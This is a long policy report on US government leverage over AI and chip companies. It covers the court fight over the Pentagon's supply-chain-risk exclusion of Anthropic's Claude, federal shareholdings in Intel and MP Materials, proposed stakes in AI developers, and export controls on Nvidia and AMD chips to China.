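The two courts interpreted different laws, so both of their readings of "supply chain risk" can stand. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had responded to a refused contract term. Part of the difference comes from what each court reviewed. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, neither of which looks much like an ordinary purchasing decision. The majority reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

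Both rulings concerned the government's power to stop buying from a company, so neither settles whether it can compel a developer to supply a model. The D.C. Circuit's answer on free speech also might not apply to an order under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic lost business because it refused a term, whereas a developer under such an order would have to make or deliver something against its will.

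### What remains in force

The exclusion under section 4713 still applies to Pentagon systems and to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling removed the designation under section 3252 and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Contractors may therefore use Claude for civilian work, and civilian agencies may buy it.

The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September. Freedom Bunker reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses. Lin cites news reports that in April the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos, an Anthropic model especially good at finding software flaws. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the government was handling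 as a whole. The government has evidently been willing to work with Anthropic when it wanted a particular capability.

Michael also described Anthropic's terms as broader than they appear in the court record. He told CNBC that they rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, but by early 2026 the two sides were arguing about only two uses. He may have been describing the standard terms rather than Anthropic's last offer.

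On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, and had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the notice rules and that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier due process decisions. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

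The D.C. Circuit had not decided the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court is sometimes less deferential to the executive than its panels. In California, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order of 26 March, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

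### What the exclusion cost Anthropic and its customers

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the month between the announcements and Lin's temporary order. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, so the announcements affected civilian business too. Several law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

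Anthropic's claim to have lost billions of dollars is harder to assess. In the California case, the company forecast that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin's order suspended the widest measures after four weeks, so the forecast gives an idea of what the full ban might have cost but is a weaker guide to the cost of the narrower exclusion that survived.

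The government argued in court that Anthropic's growth in the spring showed that the designation had done little damage to its reputation. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures. The company's stock market listing on 19 November calls for the same caution. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to Adevărul. Investors paid $83 a share eight weeks after the D.C. Circuit had upheld the exclusion, so they were willing to fund a company that could not sell Claude to the Pentagon. They might have been less willing if the government had forbidden every military contractor to deal with Anthropic.

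The shares peaked at $115.10 on the first day, closed at $97.17, and fell to about $83.50 in early trading the next day, when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. His remarks cannot explain much of the fall, since the price was already dropping.

The dispute imposed costs on contractors that were not party to it. In a brief to the California court, several trade associations described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that had to rebuild products containing Claude. These companies had no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped produce. A month after Lin removed the wider ban, the D.C. Circuit's ruling gave contractors a new worry. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that more kinds of conduct can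 now count as a supply-chain risk. A company that builds a Pentagon product around one AI model has to consider whether the department might get into a dispute with the model's developer.

Contractors may face such restrictions more often. The federal government had already restricted the use of DeepSeek by early December, when *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) described supply-chain powers as an increasingly important government tool. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is much closer than Anthropic to the kind of foreign supplier that Henderson believed Congress had in mind.

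## What does the US government gain by owning shares in chipmakers and AI developers?

The US government has so far gained money from its shareholdings but few rights over the companies. Shares can give their owner a say in how a company runs its business, which the Pentagon did not get at Anthropic by either buying Claude or excluding it. The Trump administration announced 49 investments worth $30.8 billion between January 2025 and November 2026, according to a Council on Foreign Relations tracker cited in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026). These include stakes in chipmakers, but by late November no frontier AI developer had announced a deal to give or sell the government shares.

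### What the government bought from Intel

Intel is the only American firm among the leading makers of advanced processors. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay it $8.87 billion for 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company. The government had already promised Intel this money as grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 22 August, sets out the parts of the deal:

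| Source of the money | Payment | Shares | Price per share | When the government gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022 | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | At closing, on 27 August 2025 |
| Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 | In stages, as it pays Intel |
| Warrants (rights to buy more shares) | Nothing in advance | Up to 240.5 million | $20.00 | Only if Intel owns less than 51% of its foundry business |

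Intel received the factory subsidies sooner and with fewer conditions. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the Commerce Department dropped the project milestones Intel had to reach before each payment, its claim to a share of the cash from successful projects, and most of its rules on how Intel treats its workforce. Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends, share buybacks or factories abroad, and faces limits on expansion and joint research in certain foreign countries. By becoming a shareholder, the government therefore lost some of its influence over what Intel builds.

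The shares do little to replace that influence. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat or special right to information. The Commerce Department must vote as Intel's board recommends, including on the choice of directors, except on proposals that would break the agreement or harm the company's relationship with the government. In an ordinary dispute the stake protects Intel's managers, because shareholders who want to replace them start with nearly a tenth of the votes against them. Intel's finance chief, David Zinser, said in October 2025 that the company talks to the government much as it talks to the fund manager Fidelity, and does not reveal results early (Newsio's *3 takeaways from Intel earnings* (2025)).

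The warrants have more effect on strategy. Some investors had wanted Intel to separate its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies. If Intel gave up majority ownership of the foundry before late August 2030, the government could buy 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. In August 2026 Intel sold new shares at $95, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Intel Corp — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At that price the government would gain about $18 billion at the expense of other shareholders, so the warrants discourage a sale far more than they did when Intel's shares cost about $25. They do not oblige Intel to invest in the foundry or to make any particular chip.

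Only the Secure Enclave part of the deal depends on military work. If Intel doesn't receive some of the Secure Enclave money, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the matching shares without paying and the other half lapses. These terms give Intel a reason to meet the programme's conditions but add no new ones.

The deal has done very well financially. At $95 a share, the full holding would be worth about $41 billion, including shares the government has yet to receive. Trump said in September 2026 that the deal had made the government about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). At the August price, the total comes close to that only with the warrants, which the government cannot currently exercise. The government could not sell any shares in the first year and may now sell only through offerings to a wide range of investors,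 so most of the gain is unrealized.

### How the Pentagon's stake in MP Materials differs

In July 2025, the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths go into the strong magnets used in missiles, aircraft and electric motors, and China makes most of the world's supply. The Pentagon can convert its preferred stock into ordinary shares. Together with warrants, this gave it a potential stake of about 15% and made it the company's largest shareholder.

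The contracts that came with the shares did more to secure supply than the shares themselves. For ten years, the Pentagon guarantees MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main product, a mixture of neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price is $60, roughly where it stood at the time of the deal, the Pentagon pays the other $50. It also guaranteed buyers for all the magnets a planned factory makes in its first ten years, and agreed to lend the company $150 million to expand its processing of other rare earths.

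Like the government's aircraft factories of 1940, these guarantees addressed the risk that new capacity would have no profitable market, in this case because of cheaper Chinese supply. The shares let the public benefit if the company does well, but the guarantees led the company to plan the factory. Intel received no comparable promise that anyone would buy its chips.

A similar package would make little sense for OpenAI or Anthropic now, because they have plenty of customers. It might suit a product with few civilian buyers, such as a secure data centre for classified work.

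### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

The Commerce Department has continued to exchange grants for shares. In May 2026 it agreed to give $2.013 billion to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). GlobalFoundries reportedly planned to give the government about 1% of its shares.

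AI developers would have to give up shares without getting a grant in return. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been discussing such ideas with White House officials for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate its shares.

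Trump confirmed on 5 June that his administration was considering the idea, and said the public would become "a partner with the companies". Days earlier Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed that the government take a 50% stake in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and Sanders were not that far apart on economics. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links the president's interest to growing hostility to AI companies among his supporters.

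By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Stan reports that Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." In late November, he said it was "probably not too late" for a stake in Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

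The Intel, MP Materials and quantum deals are signed agreements, but stakes in AI developers have only been discussed. Nobody has published terms specifying whether those shares would carry votes, who would manage them, or what would happen to a developer that refused.

### What 5% of OpenAI would be worth and what it could decide

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Reuters, which would make a 5% stake worth about $43 billion. In September the company was seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that price, 5% would be worth $70 billion, or about $520 for each of the roughly 135 million American households. If a fund kept the shares, earned 4% a year and paid it all out, each household would receive about $21 a year.

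A 5% shareholder could not choose OpenAI's directors, because a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has special rights to appoint and remove them. The company that runs OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law normally gives shareholders a vote on mergers and some charter changes, but a 5% stake would matter only in a close vote.

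If the government owned at least 2% of a Delaware public benefit corporation, it could sue the directors on its own for failing to balance profit with the company's public purpose, though courts give directors a lot of freedom in striking that balance. The government would have neither this power nor a vote if it accepted shares without the usual rights, and terms like those in the Intel deal would commit it to voting with the board.

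None of these rights lets a shareholder decide which requests a model refuses or whether the Pentagon gets priority. Directors and managers make those decisions. Even the 50% stake Sanders proposes, worth $700 billion at the higher valuation, would not necessarily give the government control. At OpenAI the foundation would still appoint the board, and Anthropic's founders could still outvote the government. To guarantee control, Congress would have to change those voting arrangements as well as transfer the shares.

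### The "national champions" plan

Another proposal would tie AI companies to the state without the government owning shares in them. On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The aim was to help them expand abroad and compete with Chinese rivals. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

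The Commerce Department has since selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms, to sell complete American AI systems to foreign governments and other buyers. Selected groups get help with marketing but no guaranteed contract, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. They also get faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. This programme is probably at least part of what the Journal described, although the number of companies differs.

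The armed forces have a small part in choosing the groups. When the programme began in 2025, the commerce secretary was to consult the secretary of war and three other senior officials when assessing proposals, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The Pentagon can object, but Commerce decides. The Journal's list includes Anthropic, which the Pentagon was excluding as a supply-chain risk, so the Pentagon's view of a company may count for little elsewhere in the government.

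### Which arrangements give the military a say

A golden share gives a government more control than an ordinary stake because it carries a veto over specified decisions. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's $14.1 billion sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025. The president, not the Pentagon, holds the veto, which covers decisions such as moving production abroad.

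| Arrangement | Status in late November 2026 | Who acts for the state | What it can decide | The military's say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel shares | Agreed | Commerce Department | Little, apart from votes that threaten the deal | None through the shares; some through Secure Enclave |
| MP Materials shares and guarantees | Agreed | Pentagon | What the company builds, through contracts | Direct |
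| U.S. Steel golden share | Agreed | President | Vetoes over named decisions | Only through the president |
| 5% of each leading AI developer | Discussed | Perhaps a public fund | Probably very little | None reported |
| 50% of large AI developers | Proposed by Sanders | Not settled | A great deal, if the shares carry enough votes | None reported |
| AI export groups | 33 selected | Commerce Department | Which groups get federal help | Consultation |

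The Pentagon has a direct say only at MP Materials, where it negotiated the deal and wrote its needs into contracts. A public fund would have no obvious reason to put military needs first, since its purpose would be to earn money for households.

### Whether shares align companies with the nation

Supporters of public stakes argue that taxpayers should share in the gains of industries the government already spends heavily to help. This argument is limited but sound, and the Intel deal supports it, because the government received shares for money it had planned to give away. Supporters also argue that a company partly owned by the public will serve the country's interests better. This argument is weaker, because a passive shareholder gives managers no new reason to favour American customers over foreign ones, or military customers over civilian ones. Intel earned 76% of its revenue outside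 the United States in 2024, and it warned investors that part-ownership by the US government might bring new restrictions in other countries.

Critics say companies are more likely to influence the government than the reverse. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that firms would compete to please officials and then rely on them for protection from rivals. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance tend to protect the companies already in it. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American air fares and routes, concluded that it served the airlines, and helped to abolish it. The institute also fears that if the government owned a stake in a developer, officials would press the company to change its models' output on political topics. It would rather tax AI companies or regulate them under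 general rules.

A large stake could make strict regulation expensive for the government. If a public fund held $70 billion of OpenAI shares, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the fund $7 billion. The federal government already has some interest in a profitable AI industry because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. But the tax applies to every company, while a stake gives the government a reason to favor certain ones. Altman's plan would reduce this bias among the leading developers by taking the same 5% stake in each, though the government would still have a reason to protect them from new companies and free open-weight models.

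Separating the shareholder from the regulator would help, but the Intel deal combines the two roles in the Commerce Department, which holds the shares, pays the subsidies and issues export licences for chips. The department also has a financial interest in other companies' licences, because the government takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from some chip sales to China.

The best evidence so far that a formal holding can change a company's decisions comes from the steel industry. R Street reports that the administration used its special veto rights to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Supporters can call this a success for American industry, and critics a cost imposed on the company for political reasons. The government's Intel shares do not give it a veto of this kind.

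The government has also influenced chipmakers without owning any shares in them. In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged conflicts of interest involving China, but changed his mind after they met. The government took its stake in Intel within weeks. Trump went further at Nvidia, in which the government has no stake. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of affairs, including one with a woman US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The board reinstated him eleven days later. Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the commerce and treasury secretaries had all pressed it to do so, according to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, an AP report published by WFTV.

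Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia said its board had relied on senior officials in concluding that Huang posed no national security risk. According to Osmonbekov, Trump said he had also assured the directors that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible breaches of export controls or securities law if they rehired Huang. This is close to what critics of public stakes fear, since a president offered a company leniency while pressing it to make the decision he wanted. It suggests that preventing the government from owning shares would not prevent such bargains, although a stake would add a financial motive for them.

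Trump also had a personal interest in the outcome, since he held between $12.5 million and $58 million in Nvidia investments at the end of 2025. The White House says outside institutions manage them without his involvement. Democrats have promised to investigate his role at Nvidia once they take control of Congress in January, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*.

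## How do export controls shape the companies that make AI chips?

Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell advanced chips to China, even though the government owns no shares in the company. Since 2022 this power has influenced which chips American companies design, where they sell them and how much they must find out about their customers. A civilian office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs the controls, but the government justifies them mainly as a way to slow China's military modernisation.

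### How a chip control works

BIS first sets a performance limit, measured mainly by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A seller needs a licence to send a chip above the limit to certain countries, of which there were about 40 before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS is strictest with Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also depends on who owns the data centre, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, just as it would for one in Shanghai. The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments review applications alongside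 Commerce, so the Pentagon can object to a sale, but it does not issue the licence.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of named firms. Exporters need a licence to send these firms even goods that other customers in the same country can buy freely. In December 2024 BIS added 140 firms, most of them Chinese. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, the reasons included making advanced chips and supporting military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms into military development.

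Under the "foreign direct product rule", BIS can control a product made entirely abroad if its maker used American software, technology or equipment. TSMC's factories in Taiwan depend on American machines, so BIS can stop TSMC from making an advanced chip for a Chinese customer, even if the design is Chinese. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes how, in December 2024, BIS also claimed authority over sales to certain listed factories of almost any foreign chipmaking machine that contains an American chip. BIS told sellers to presume that every machine contains one.

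### Chips designed to fit the limits

In 2022 the US government told Nvidia that its best chips might go to a "military end use" in China, according to a company filing quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. Rules issued that October then required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the link between chips. Nvidia slowed the link and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

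A year later BIS dropped the limit on link speed and began to measure performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries to stop companies from sending chips through them to China. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose processing power was just below the new limit.

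| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Limit that mattered | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 4,800 TPP and 600 GB per second together (2022) | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | The same | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | The same | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2,400 TPP for a chip of its density (2023) | No licence needed until April 2025 |
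| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 21,000 TPP for individual review (2026) | Licence needed; approval possible |

The H20 was weak at training models, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running them. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it and for AMD's similar MI308. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that, according to Nvidia, the government saw a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. The government lifted the ban that summer.

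John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected that the government was comparing the H20 with the best American chips. He wanted BIS to compare it with the best chip China could produce in quantity, and to keep the limit just ahead of that chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. His method would address the military concern better, because the limit would depend on what a sale adds to China's own supply. It would be harder for chip companies, which take years to design a product and would have to guess how good Chinese chips will be when it is ready.

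### The worldwide framework that never took effect

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the rule sorted countries into tiers, with 18 close partners in the first tier, and capped how much computing power many of the others could receive. The rule also covered some model weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but shortly before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

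Another rule from the same month remained in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packagers new duties to check who their customers really are. They must presume that an advanced processor needs a licence unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS trusts the company that designed it.

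Dropping the worldwide framework left exporters unsure whether the older rule about Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it had applied continuously since November 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says nobody knows how many chips such companies received in the intervening year.

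### Licences in exchange for revenue

In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that the company had licences and was prepared to pay, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

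The arrangement had legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge fees for export licences. The arrangement also changed the purpose of a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, since earlier governments had refused to bargain with China over controls. Officials interviewed for The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) suggested that the change was less deliberate. They described a National Security Council that had lost much of its technical staff and a Commerce Department that put trade talks first while tens of thousands of licence applications waited.

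In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 in China, this time in return for a 25% cut. He argued that the sales would help American companies by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The government collects this money through an import tariff, which Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes as a 25% charge on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad and could go straight to China, but BIS considers H200 sales favourably only if the chips are tested in the United States and shipped from there. They therefore have to pass through American customs. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China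 and Macau* suggests that this arrangement may be a way round the ban on licence fees.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the other conditions. BIS now judges applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips one by one, where it previously expected to refuse them. The seller must certify that:

- exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
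- chip factories will not divert capacity from American users;
- shipments of each product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American users;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment.

The first two conditions resemble a priority order under the Defense Production Act, except that they give priority to all American customers rather than to the armed forces. Congress considered a similar requirement for its 2026 defence law but removed it after Nvidia objected, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Commerce then imposed a version through licence conditions, but only on companies that want to sell these chips to China.

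### Why 879,868 approvals led to few shipments

Licence applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the 2018 law to publish data on applications from Nvidia and AMD. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the companies sought to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

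The Commerce Department's approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Together, these four companies received approval for almost a third of the total. The Pentagon had already put all four on its public list of companies that it alleges have links to the Chinese military, though the list does not itself bar them from buying chips.

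Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. The H200 matches the H100 in processing power and the MI325X exceeds it, so that capacity would have nearly doubled if all the approved chips had arrived.

Very few H200s reached China. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients that it aimed to start shipping them before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, according to Reuters, with initial orders expected to total about 40,000 to 80,000 chips. By May about ten companies had permission to buy the chips, but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who heads BIS, told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. His testimony is consistent with the licensing data, because a licence allows a sale but doesn't require it. Mathur notes that the orders in the data he describes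 are marked "not shipped". On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

The conditions probably explain part of the gap. AMD had approval to ship roughly 225,000 chips to ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi. Under the 50% limit, it could ship them all only if it shipped about 450,000 of the same model to American users. The Chinese government must also approve the imports, and it has its own reasons to favour domestic suppliers.

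### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. BIS had banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but had not made clear whether this covered a foreign data centre that sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served demand from these customers.

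The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far below the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train frontier models. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

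The data centre must also get its own licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips are installed, and data centres already serving them have 90 days to obtain one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip seller must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre will not provide this information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping.

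The rule also requires a licence for nearly all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller files reports, which are due monthly according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because a Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence while Microsoft or Amazon can equip a site in the same city without one.

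BIS has also put some chip designers at a disadvantage by making it harder for factories to treat a chip as uncontrolled if its designer comes from outside a group of favoured countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers from Israel, an American ally, unless BIS has already approved them.

The Pentagon has little visible role in the rule, although its concerns feature prominently. BIS argues that rented chips could train models for weapons, cyber attacks and espionage, but its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. The commerce secretary can add further countries after consulting the secretary of state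 or the national security adviser, but need not consult the secretary of war.

A data-centre company could challenge the rule by citing BIS's earlier positions. The bureau used to advise that export controls did not cover cloud services because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. It now argues that the ban on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company has covered rented computing since 2023, which could make past business unlawful.

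### Nvidia's board in November 2026

Export controls influence which chips companies design and where they can sell them. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower chip-to-chip connections and fell within the limits. The United States tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover those chips too, and Nvidia developed the less powerful H20 for the Chinese market. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion that quarter for excess inventory and purchase commitments.

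Five days later, and a day after BIS announced the new rule, Nvidia created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Its three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson, will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts in law, security and trade. The company's security and trade compliance teams now report to the committee as well as to the chief executive. The directors therefore get information without depending on a chief executive whose business benefits from more sales.

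On the same day, Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. On 23 November, after hearing from senior US officials about the security risk, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Nvidia. Nvidia's share price rose by about a third that day. The board's investigation continues under independent directors, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer, a new position. The Securities and Exchange Commission has reportedly opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

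On security matters, Nvidia's directors could hardly judge their chief executive independently, as a board normally would, because only the government has the intelligence needed to assess a security risk, and it also decides on the company's export licences.

In *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, Tatlow (2026) argues that Nvidia is still private but has become more "national", and that Chinese AI laboratories may be the first to suffer from closer scrutiny of its sales. The new committee is only partial evidence for this, because no government official sits on it and Nvidia has announced no power for it to block a sale. The government also had aims beyond security. Trump and Vice President Vance intervened partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, a compilation of news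 reports. If the president values a chip company for its contribution to American industry, he may be less willing to enforce export controls against it.

### Do the controls limit China's military?

The military argument for the controls is plausible but hard to verify. The Justice Department has called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News, and a chip that trains a commercial model can also train one for intelligence analysis. But the buyers in the licensing data are mostly internet companies, and the public record does not show how much of their computing power the Chinese military uses. The controls are better understood as a limit on China's whole AI industry, including whatever part the military uses.

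Smuggling weakens that limit. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The charges are unproven. Authorities have also spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, sent Nvidia chips to China. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in late November, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies had wanted it listed, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Listing is an administrative step that does not establish guilt, but the delay suggests that enforcement depends on Commerce's willingness to act as well as on evidence.

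Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require makers to verify the location of advanced chips and report diversion. HeadTopics reports that Nvidia has built optional software for customers that can show which country a chip is in, but opposes making it compulsory. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long maintained that there is no evidence of chip smuggling to China. Nvidia's supporters argue more narrowly that a manufacturer cannot track every product after sale. Location checks would weaken that defence and make the company responsible for knowing where its chips are.

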